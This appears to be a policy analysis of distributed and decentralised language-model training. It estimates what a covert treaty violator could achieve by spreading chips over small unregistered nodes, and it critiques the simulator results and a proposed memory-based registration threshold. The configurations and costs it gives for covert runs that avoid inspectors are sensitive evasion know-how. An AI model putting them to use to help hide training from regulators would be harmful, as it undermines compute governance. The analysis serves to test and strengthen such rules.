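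This works poorly over slow links because the nodes have to communicate for every small batch instead of once every H steps. Covenant-72B did not split its layers between sites, but we can use its dimensions to estimate the delay. Each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token, so a passage of 2,048 tokens produces 268 megabits of activations in 16-bit format, which take 2.7 seconds to send in each direction at 100 Mbit/s. A room of 16 H100s, even in slower 16-bit arithmetic, needs only about 0.07 seconds to do the calculations for half the model, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

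Communication takes up a smaller share of training time for larger models. Epoch AI cites a square-cube law, under which traffic between stages grows in proportion to the width of the layers, while computation grows with the square of the width. At the speeds above, however, a developer would still have to compress the activations heavily.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) did this over the public internet. Their company, Pluralis Research, designed its model so that the signals between stages occupy a much smaller space than usual, which cut the traffic about a hundredfold. In the example above, that would cut a transfer to 0.03 seconds, less than the calculation takes. *Agora* divided a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages and kept many copies of each stage on different machines. Coordinating programs sent each batch through one machine per stage, favouring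 faster machines and skipping failed ones. Copies of the same stage averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background to stay consistent.

Heavily compressing activations can also reduce quality, and the loss repeats at each boundary between stages. In Rahman's conservative case, this loss leaves an eight-stage pipeline with only 56 per cent of its compute. An operator would therefore avoid pipelines if the model fits on one node, but a pipeline lets a group of small rooms train a model too large for any one of them.

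### Runs that people have completed

Several groups have now pre-trained language models over the internet. The table calculates each run's size with the 6 × N × D formula.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | DiLoCo, 8-bit updates |
| Consilience (2025, first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | compressed updates at every step |
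| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | SparseLoCo |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | pipeline over the internet |

Rahman calls Covenant-72B the largest published run based on DiLoCo. It used nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft would allow. An average of 16.9 participants, and at most 20, contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part at some point. Each participant had at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. In each round, participants trained separately for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates. At that pace, the run's roughly 6,200 rounds would take about three months.

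The finished model did about as well as good models from 2023. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 of 70 billion parameters, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse than Llama 2 on some common-sense tests. The two models were trained on different data, so we can't isolate the effect of distance by comparing them. Earlier models trained over the internet scored much lower on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent, and Consilience scored 24.2, no better than guessing among four answers.

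Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took only 70 seconds per round, so participants spent 94.5 per cent of the time in the training phase. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was 82 per cent. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the speed limits they state, 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. At those speeds, a 2 GB update would take about 145 seconds to upload, and downloading 19 others would take about ten minutes. Some participants probably had faster connections, or part of the transfer overlapped with training. The 94.5 per cent also measures only the time spent in training, and the number of tokens processed in each window implies that the chips ran at only about a quarter of their rated speed.

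Covenant-72B also used nodes large enough to require registration. A node of eight B200s amounts to about 18 H100-equivalents, judging by the speed Rahman lists for a closely related chip, which is just above the threshold of 16 in MIRI's draft. The run is strong evidence that the method works at this scale, but nobody has yet published an equivalent run on nodes that would all fall below the threshold.

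Pluralis-8B comes closer in hardware but not in size. Its 330 contributed machines were mostly consumer graphics cards, and Avraham and colleagues counted that machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over the 40 days. Per unit of computing power, it processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a central group of H100s, and its loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference model. It used about a nineteenth of the FLOP of Covenant-72B.

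0G Labs (2026) says it trained a larger model, the 107-billion-parameter DiLoCoX-107B, in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections. It developed the model with China Mobile. A parameter count does not show how much training a model received, so it cannot show which run used more FLOP. The company began retraining the model publicly in March 2026 and promised to release the weights.

Post-training has spread over even more machines. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to apply reinforcement learning to an existing model of 32 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI. Most of the nodes only generated attempts at tasks, which requires no gradients. They could use a version of the model that was a few steps old, so long delays do much less harm than in pre-training. These nodes used about four times as much compute as those that updated the weights.

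### One owner or many volunteers

Most of these runs pooled machines that belonged to different people, which a covert run by a state or a company would not do. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed calling training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates chips at several distant places, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and no central body is in charge.

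Large companies already do the first kind. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained across several data centres. Companies do this mainly because a single place may not be able to supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. These sites would be enormous and linked by dedicated fibre, so such runs would do little to hide training from a regulator.

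Volunteers in a training project may send useless or malicious updates, so Covenant-72B needed a validator that tested whether each update lowered the loss. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. A single owner can trust its own machines, buy identical chips and keep them running. A volunteer project also has to advertise for members, which makes it hard to keep secret. Kryś and colleagues are concerned that governments might find nobody with the power to switch off a fully decentralised project, although no project had reached that stage when they wrote.

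Epoch AI's December 2025 assessment of how far training over the internet can scale deals mainly with volunteers. It estimates how much later methods could add to INTELLECT-1, which used 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger and, because larger models need proportionally more text, about 64 times the compute. Sending updates during training could double the model size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would raise the total to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI cautions that researchers have not tested many of the methods at scale or in combination, but it does not expect bandwidth to be the limiting factor soon.

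Epoch AI expects chips to be the limiting factor. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Running at that speed for 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The size of internet training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI still thought it unlikely that volunteers would gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. If internet runs grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, they would reach about 10^25 FLOP by March 2027.

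A limit on recruitment is a poor guide to what a state or rich company could do in breach of a treaty, because either could buy chips or divert some it already owns. Nor would the violator need to reach the frontier to exceed the limit in MIRI's draft. A run twice the size of Covenant-72B would nearly reach that limit, and one ten times the size would be well past it.

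## What a covert run would cost under a compute threshold alone

Covenant-72B stayed below MIRI's limit, and its nodes were slightly too large to escape registration. Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a violator could do with more, smaller nodes. It extrapolates to larger runs from the losses researchers measured in smaller experiments. Anyone can use it online or inspect its code.

The violator in the model is a well-funded developer who spreads chips over nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents each. The nodes exchange updates over 100 Mbit/s connections. The developer has up to 740 days to finish the run, and the authorities are actively looking for it. Because no rule limits memory, the developer can choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. For example, a node of 50 A100s stays within the compute limit but has more than three times the memory of 16 H100s.

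### From operations to useful compute

Chips at scattered sites waste some of their work. The simulator accounts for this in two steps:

local-equivalent compute = throughput × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Throughput here means the total operations that go into training, 6 × N × D, and not a speed. The factor η (eta) is the share that remains after the losses from distribution, and it is a product of up to four smaller factors:

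η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H covers the loss from synchronizing only every H steps. Rahman sets it to 1 − α × log10(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a model of 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps between exchanges leave about 91 per cent of the compute.
- η_comp covers the loss from compressing updates. It is 0.99 at the default compression of 150 times, a setting that was only 16 times before Covenant-72B showed that more was possible.
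- η_rep covers the loss from averaging replicas that have drifted apart. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and dominates most of the results.
- η_act covers the loss from compressing activations, and applies only when a pipeline splits the model over several nodes.

The second step corrects for models that are too small. For any amount of compute there is a best balance between parameters and text, called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 DeepMind model. The simulator's results imply a balance of about 26 tokens per parameter. A covert developer often cannot train a model large enough to reach this balance, because the model has to fit in the memory of one node. The developer can then use more compute only by training the same small model on more text, which helps less and less. The factor χ (chi) converts the result into the compute that a developer free to choose any model size would need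 for equal quality.

In one simulated run, 34 nodes train a model of 160 billion parameters on about 29 trillion tokens. A developer using the same number of operations in one data centre would choose roughly 420 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. This mismatch reduces the covert run's local-equivalent compute by more than a third.

### Where the 740 days come from

A developer who wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for a long time, or wait and start with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Suppose these together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run that lasts T years up to that date is then worth an amount proportional to

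T × e^(−gT)

because starting T years earlier means going without T years of improvement. This is largest when T = 1/g. Any longer run would lose to one that started later.

Rahman takes this rule from earlier work by Epoch AI and assumes that under a treaty, computing power per dollar would grow by 6 per cent a year, software efficiency by 50 per cent and spending by 3 per cent. Natural logarithms turn these into continuous rates:

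T = 1 ÷ (ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) = 1 ÷ (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) = 2.03 years, or 740 days

The same formula gives about four and a half months at the growth rates Rahman uses for today's unregulated industry.

The limit depends most on how fast algorithms improve. If they kept improving threefold a year, as they do in the unregulated case, the limit would fall to about ten months even with hardware and spending nearly frozen. If the treaty stopped algorithmic progress, the limit would rise to more than 11 years. The formula leaves out the risk of getting caught, which grows with every month of operation. Rahman acknowledges this but points out that a faster run needs more sites and more money, which also attract attention. He expects that some violators would still choose runs of up to two years.

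### The simulated runs

The table gives the cheapest arrangement the simulator finds for each target. GH200s are Nvidia chips with the same speed as H100s but up to 144 GB of memory each.

| Target | Nodes | Hardware cost | η | Local-equivalent compute | χ | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 (16 H100s each) | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
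| DeepSeek-V3's compute | 7 (16 GH200s each) | $6.3 million | 0.60 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 (16 GH200s each) | $31 million | 0.37 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B's compute | 625 (50 A100s each) | $441 million | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 (16 H100s each) | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

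The first row is easy to check. An H100 has a rated speed of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. With 40 per cent utilisation, 32 of them perform

32 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400 = 1.6 × 10^24 operations

in 740 days. Multiplying by 0.80 gives the table's 1.3 × 10^24. The cost also checks out: 32 chips at $25,000 each come to $800,000, and Rahman roughly doubles this for servers and other equipment. Electricity, rent and wages are extra.

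Two nodes leave little margin. They need about 19 months to reach 10^24 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, provided they sustain 8-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation throughout. If they ran at a quarter of their rated speed, as Covenant-72B's chips did, they would finish the run at 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer could close that gap by adding a third node for another $800,000, and the total price would still be very low for a state or a company.

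At 40 per cent utilisation, the last row's 75,296 chips would perform 3.8 × 10^27 operations in 740 days, but dividing the row's local-equivalent compute by η gives only 2.5 × 10^26, a fifteenth as much. This run splits each copy of the model over two nodes and synchronizes every three steps, so the chips probably sit idle most of the time while data crosses the 100 Mbit/s links. In one data centre, the same chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than three weeks.

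Faster connections reduce the cost. For 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, the simulator puts it at $119 million at 30 Mbit/s, $31 million at 100 Mbit/s and $13 million at 1 Gbit/s. A central cluster would cost about $10 million at the same prices. Latency has little effect on the cost, because each data exchange takes far longer than a signal takes to travel between sites.

These figures also suggest that a hidden run would be less conspicuous than MIRI has described. In an April 2026 summary of the work, MIRI wrote that a distributed run would need tens of thousands of nodes, each with visiting technicians. The largest run in the table needs fewer than 5,000 nodes, and a run can break MIRI's own limit with two or three.

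### A run of six months

A violator worried about inspectors might not want to wait two years. Rahman writes that even over six months, the simulated configurations "exceed the relevant compute thresholds by wide margins". This is true of the larger configurations if the relevant threshold is MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, but false for the configuration in the first row.

Six months is about a quarter of 740 days, so each run performs about a quarter of the operations. The two-node run reaches only 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, less than a third of MIRI's limit. The seven-node run also falls short, at about 8 × 10^23. The 34-node run reaches 2.5 × 10^24, well past MIRI's limit but only a quarter of the 10^25 it was designed for. The run designed for 10^26 reaches 2.5 × 10^25.

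A violator would need about ten nodes with 16 GH200s each, costing about $9 million, to pass 10^24 FLOP in six months. The node count is estimated from how η falls between the seven-node and 34-node runs. The broader conclusion still holds, since a state or a large company can easily afford $9 million, but the $1.6 million figure assumes that nobody notices the run for a year and a half.

### Breaking a limit and gaining capability

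A legal limit on FLOP normally counts all the operations that chips perform, whether or not they improve the model. Rahman's targets are in local-equivalent compute, which is harder to reach. The prices for breaking each threshold therefore overstate the cost of merely crossing the legal limit.

At the simulator's assumed speed, one node of 16 GH200s performs 8.1 × 10^23 operations in 740 days. Thirteen such nodes, costing about $12 million, would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 in that time. Exceeding California's threshold of 10^26 would take about 124 nodes and cost $112 million, compared with the $3.8 billion in the table.

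A run that crosses the threshold this way produces a weaker model than its compute suggests. Even the $3.8 billion run, which reaches 10^26 FLOP after losses from distribution, produces a model only as good as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of well-allocated centralized training would. The model has 180 billion parameters and is trained on 51 times as much text as is optimal for that size. About 415 H100s in one building could train an equally good model in the same 740 days for about $21 million. The violator would be paying about 180 times as much to avoid using a building that inspectors could find.

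Extra spending adds very little compute at this scale. The simulated run targeting GPT-5's estimated compute uses 2,880 nodes, costs $2.3 billion and comes to 1.9 × 10^25 after both adjustments. Spending another $1.5 billion to reach the 10^26 target raises that adjusted total by only about 10 per cent.

The small runs are much more efficient. A run on seven nodes costs $6.3 million and gives the equivalent of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, with almost no loss from a badly sized model. The 10^26 run costs about 600 times as much and gives the equivalent of six times as much compute. If a treaty is meant to keep models at or below DeepSeek-V3's level, the cheap runs are the main problem. If it only needs to prevent models far beyond that level, a limit on node size already makes evasion very expensive.

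### How close this comes to the frontier

Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models", but the paper's quality measure doesn't support this. The best result on that measure is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which equals the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, and is about a third of the estimate for GPT-5.

Newer evidence makes the claim more plausible. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reported that many of the 2026 Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used far less. A hidden run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be within a factor of five of those models.

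OpenAI's figures also support this. In November 2026 the company published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In the newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi noted little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. If so, a pre-trained model of GPT-4's quality, which the larger simulated runs could produce, was good enough to build a leading model on until late 2025.

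Post-training accounts for large differences in ability. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 have almost identical pre-training losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A violator would need reinforcement learning as good as a leading laboratory's to turn a decent pre-trained model into something like o3, and the simulator does not cover that stage.

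The comparison with late 2025 is also becoming outdated. Pre-training at OpenAI began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and thezvi calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. Fithian's rough estimate of the chips behind GPT-6 Astra implies about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times the value of the simulator's best run. Compute figures also give little information about the algorithms used. The Claude models below 10^26 FLOP used Anthropic's own methods, which an outsider would not have.

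A violator with a leading laboratory's staff and methods could therefore plausibly reach the frontier of late 2025 with one of the larger hidden runs. Reaching the frontier of December 2026 looks much harder, and the simulator does not show that an outsider could do it.

### How far the model goes beyond its evidence

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The conclusions extrapolate from these results to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of replicas. The seven-node run stays within the tested number of replicas, but its model is ten times as large as the largest one tested. The runs with hundreds or thousands of nodes are far beyond the tested range in both model size and number of replicas.

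Much depends on how the performance lost by averaging replicas changes with scale. The best measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one to eight replicas, tuning the settings separately for each combination. They then trained a few models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with settings predicted from the smaller ones. The replicas synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows the difference in final loss compared with ordinary data-parallel training. A positive number means a worse model.

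| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Training with eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters raises loss by 1.1 per cent, which is about as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.25 would raise it on the paper's fitted curve for ordinary training.

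The simulator's estimates are more pessimistic than this. For seven replicas of a 160-billion-parameter model, it assumes a loss equivalent to a factor of 1.67, although the trend in the table suggests that a model this large should lose less than a 2.4-billion-parameter model. This supports Rahman's statement that the extrapolations usually err against the violator, at least for small numbers of nodes.

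However, the trend may not hold. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, and at 10 billion parameters these curves predicted that four replicas would slightly beat ordinary training. They did 0.3 per cent worse. The curves correctly predicted that two replicas would beat ordinary training, and better settings might have helped the run with four. But they got the direction of a small effect wrong after only a fourfold increase in model size, which is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for 2,353 replicas.

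Covenant-72B, trained with an average of 17 replicas, provides a test at a larger size. Rahman says that it validated the simulator and exceeded several of the simulator's cautious assumptions. The closest comparison is K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in an ordinary cluster with about 14 per cent more compute. Lidin and colleagues found that Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of seven benchmarks and did slightly to moderately worse on the other four. The simulator would roughly suggest that distributing training across that many replicas wasted half of Covenant-72B's compute. A result this close would be surprising if so, although better training text may have hidden some of the loss.

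Long runs can also go wrong in ways that a formula for average losses misses. Late in training, Covenant-72B's loss stopped improving until its developers reduced the size of the shared update. A covert developer would have to solve such problems in a much larger run that nobody has tried.

The correction for small models could be too large or too small. The scaling law behind χ comes from models trained with at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than the smallest run in the simulator's table. Charles and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times the optimal amount of text and found that DiLoCo held up about as well as ordinary training. But they used at most four replicas, and the two most expensive runs in the simulator's table use 26 and 51 times the optimal amount of text.

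Such runs would also need far more text than anyone has assembled. Rahman lists unlimited good data among the assumptions that favour the violator, and writes that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens. Based on the table's figures, the 10^26 run would need even more, about 235 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion, according to Epoch AI. The developer would have to repeat the same text many times or generate artificial text, and the simulator makes no deduction for the resulting loss of quality.

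It also assumes that every node finishes its work on time. Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained Llama 3.1-405B. At that rate, the two-node run would have about 11 failures in 740 days, while the 4,706-node run would have about 36 a day. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo keep training going, but somebody still has to visit the sites to repair the machines.

Other assumptions are unfavorable to the violator. The simulator includes only published methods, although developers keep finding better ones, and most of its results assume slower downloads than the average American home connection of 310 Mbit/s. It also treats all overtraining as waste, but developers often choose to train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Rahman therefore thinks χ penalizes modest overtraining too heavily. This objection is fair for the seven-node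 run, which uses 1.4 times the optimal amount of text, but few developers would choose a ratio of 51 if they had room for a larger model.

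## What the memory threshold changes

A threshold based only on speed lets an evader choose chips with a lot of memory. A room of 50 A100s, which stays just under the speed limit, has 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s. Unless the developer uses a pipeline, each room must hold the whole model, so a room of A100s can train a much larger model than a room of H100s.

Rahman writes that every threshold for registering or reporting clusters had this gap, because all of them measured only speed. For example, the reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 applied to clusters above 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 300 Gbit/s. Its threshold for operations per second was about 6,300 times the one in MIRI's draft, and the rule had no memory threshold.

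### The added words

MIRI's April 2026 amendment added "or accelerator memory" to the definition of a covered chip cluster. A group of chips must now be registered if either its speed or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The amendment gives the memory limit as 1,280 GB. Sixteen H100s have exactly that much, so they can still go unregistered. The amendment did not change the criteria for deciding which chips count as one group.

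Scher and colleagues still treat speed as the main measure, because they think it matters more than memory in training. They added the memory clause specifically to hinder distributed training. Rahman chose 1,280 GB to match the memory of the machine already used to set the speed limit.

The wording needs some repair. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of speed, so memory "greater than 16 H100-equivalents" has no meaning without the sentence that gives the number of gigabytes. Article V, which sets out the duty to register, still describes a covered cluster as chips "with capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents". It refers back to the amended definition, which should prevail, but the owner of 50 A100s could argue that it doesn't. Negotiators could fix this by writing 1,280 GB into both the definition and Article V.

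The clause also reduces the number of high-memory chips that fit in an unregistered room. Only 16 A100s fit within 1,280 GB, and together they run at about 5 H100-equivalents. The maximum number of GH200s, which have up to 144 GB each, drops from 16 to eight. An evader who wants the fastest unregistered room would therefore switch to H100s, which reach the speed and memory limits at the same time.

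### The best size of run for one room

The memory threshold lowers the size of the largest model that one room can train from about 250 billion parameters to about 91 billion. (Rahman's text gives the first figure as 240 billion, but the results table gives 250 billion.) The smaller figure assumes 8-bit training. Sixteen A100s, which have to train in 16-bit arithmetic, would hold only 80 billion parameters.

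The smaller a model is, the sooner further training becomes inefficient. The 2022 Chinchilla study trained more than 400 models and found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens of text per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the study's published model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but the best ratio stayed at about 20 whichever sizes they used. Rahman's simulator implies a ratio of about 26.

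Neither Rahman nor MIRI published the next calculation, but it explains much of what the threshold does. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, then D = r × N, and the formula C = 6 × N × D becomes

C = 6 × r × N²

For a model of 91 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, this gives

6 × 20 × (91 × 10^9)² = 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP

At 26 tokens per parameter, the result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest model that fits in an unregistered room is therefore best trained with about 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. This seems to be a coincidence, since Rahman based the memory figure on 16 H100s and MIRI chose the training limit for other reasons.

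The compute for the best training run grows with the square of the parameter count N, so a modest cut in memory shrinks that run substantially. For a model with 250 billion parameters, the best run is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold reduces model size by a factor of 2.7 and the compute for the best run by a factor of about 7.5.

The formula also shows which memory threshold would suit a different training limit. At 14 bytes and 20 tokens per parameter, a room needs this much memory before it can hold the best-sized model for a run at the limit:

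| Training limit | Best-sized model | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion parameters | 1,280 GB |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 4,000 GB |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion | 13,000 GB |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 40,000 GB |

A treaty that banned training only above 10^27 FLOP, as two of the proposals described earlier would, could set its memory threshold about 30 times as high as MIRI's and the compute-optimal model would still be too large for the memory in an unregistered room. If negotiators raise the training limit by some factor, they can raise the memory threshold by only the square root of that factor.

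### How much an evader loses by overtraining

An evader who wants to go far beyond 10^24 FLOP could keep the 91-billion-parameter model and train it on much more text. The formula behind the 20-token rule shows why this becomes less and less productive:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the loss, E is the part that no amount of training can remove, and the other two terms are the losses from having too few parameters and too little text. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from many training runs. With N fixed at 91 billion parameters, more text shrinks only the last term. If α and β are equal, the two avoidable terms are the same size when compute is split optimally between parameters and text, so from that point even unlimited text would remove only half of the avoidable loss.

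We can convert this to FLOP by setting both exponents to 0.35, which is close to published estimates, and assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the best-balanced run that would produce an equally good model, before any losses from distribution.

| Compute used | 91 billion parameters | 250 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.7 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
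| 10^26 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 |

At 10^24 FLOP, the evader loses nothing by giving up the larger model, which would be too big for so little training. At 10^25 FLOP, the memory threshold reduces the value of the evader's compute by about a third, and at 10^26 by about two-thirds. This limit tightens gradually. On these assumptions, a 91-billion-parameter model could in principle match a well-balanced run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but only with unlimited text.

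The simulator's penalties are harsher. In Rahman's tests of different connection speeds, two runs train a 91-billion-parameter model with almost the same local-equivalent compute, 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The correction for model size reduces these figures to 5.7 × 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^24, although by Rahman's definitions the two models should be nearly equally good. The gap seems to arise because χ depends on all the text the nodes process, including the share of the work that η has already discounted. If so, the simulator counts part of the loss twice and exaggerates the harm that overtraining does to runs with many nodes.

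Neither calculation includes the lower running cost of a smaller model, which can justify heavy overtraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. The most overtrained run in Rahman's table uses about 1,300 tokens per parameter.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how small a model a developer should train, and on how much data, if the finished model will make many attempts at each problem. One attempt by a model with N parameters takes about 2 × N operations per token, so k attempts take 2 × N × k. A 91-billion-parameter model can make nearly three attempts with the compute that a 250-billion-parameter model uses for one. They fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that, once they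 counted the compute for these attempts, the best choice was a much smaller and more heavily trained model than Chinchilla recommends. They then trained such models, which did better than Chinchilla-sized ones with the same inference compute, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning.

This weakens the case for the memory threshold, but only for some uses. Roberts and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily check the answers, as with code that can be tested. All their models had fewer than 1 billion parameters. An evader who mainly wanted a model to write and test software might lose little from the threshold, but one who needed a single reliable answer would lose more.

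Model design can recover some of the loss too. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that these models can beat ordinary models under the same memory limit, although people usually regard them as wasteful of memory. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) examined designs that pass the text through the same layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. For a fixed amount of training compute, the best predicted design used its layers twice when it had 3 GB for the weights, but only once, with more experts, when it had 10 GB. These models were far smaller than 91 billion parameters, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

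### Splitting the model between rooms

The evader can instead keep the larger model and split it across rooms in a pipeline. At 14 bytes per parameter, a model of 250 billion parameters needs 3,500 GB of memory, so each copy requires three rooms with 16 H100s each. The rooms must also exchange activations, which *ResBM* (2026) describes as fundamentally harder to compress than gradients.

The direct loss of quality may be fairly small. Rahman conservatively estimates that an eight-stage pipeline keeps 56 per cent of its compute. That pipeline has seven boundaries, so it keeps about 92 per cent at each one. A three-stage pipeline has two boundaries and would keep about 85 per cent overall. The evader may lose more from chips sitting idle while activations cross a slow connection.

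Better compression could reduce that delay. *Subspace Networks* (2025) reports a test in which an 8-billion-parameter model was split across four regions, with links as slow as 60 Mbit/s. The model learned at least as quickly as it did in one region, where the slowest link ran at 16 Gbit/s. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls this kind of training well established. That is fair for models of about 8 billion parameters, but a covert developer would be splitting a model 20 or 30 times as large between much faster machines, which would wait longer on the same links. Splitting a model that large therefore still slows training, but the delay is likely to shrink, and the memory threshold would then lose much of its effect on large runs.

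### How much it adds to the cost

MIRI and Rahman agree that the threshold would force an evader to use about five times as many nodes, but they give different figures for the added cost. MIRI wrote in April that the change "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training frontier-scale models. In a paper published the following month, Rahman estimates an increase of roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP, from $31 million to about $46 million. The two estimates may refer to different sizes of run or different versions of the simulator, and neither source includes a table of results with the threshold in force.

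The figures for nodes and cost are also hard to reconcile. Without the memory threshold, the cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP uses 34 rooms, and five times as many would be 170. At Rahman's prices, a room of 16 H100s costs about $807,000, so 170 rooms would cost $137 million, four and a half times the original price. An evader with $46 million could equip only 57 rooms.

The figures are more consistent if the evader keeps using A100s. The threshold allows 16 A100s in a room that used to hold 50, so five rooms hold 80. That is 60 per cent more hardware in five times as many places, and the hardware increase falls between the two published estimates of cost. It also fits MIRI's explanation that the number of nodes rises because each one can hold fewer chips. But the cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP does not use A100s, and an evader who had to start again could buy H100s instead. The threshold therefore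 seems to multiply the number of sites for a run of this size by between 1.7 and five, with the higher figure applying to evaders who are limited to older chips.

Rahman's paper also gives two inconsistent thresholds. It recommends 1,280 GB, but a later passage states that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more, "usually 17 or more specialized AI chips", would need registration. The 4,000 GB figure is almost certainly a mistake, because 17 H100s hold 1,360 GB, just above the recommended threshold. It would be a serious mistake in a treaty, because an evader could avoid registering a room of 50 A100s by removing one chip, and rooms of 16 GH200s, with 2,304 GB each, would not need registration.

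### Which runs it affects

Rahman's results let us check where the memory threshold makes a difference. For each target, the simulator found the cheapest arrangement under the speed limit alone. If each node in that arrangement holds no more than 1,280 GB, adding the memory threshold changes nothing.

| Target of the run | Chips in each node | Memory per node | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | No |
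| DeepSeek-V3's compute | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | Yes |
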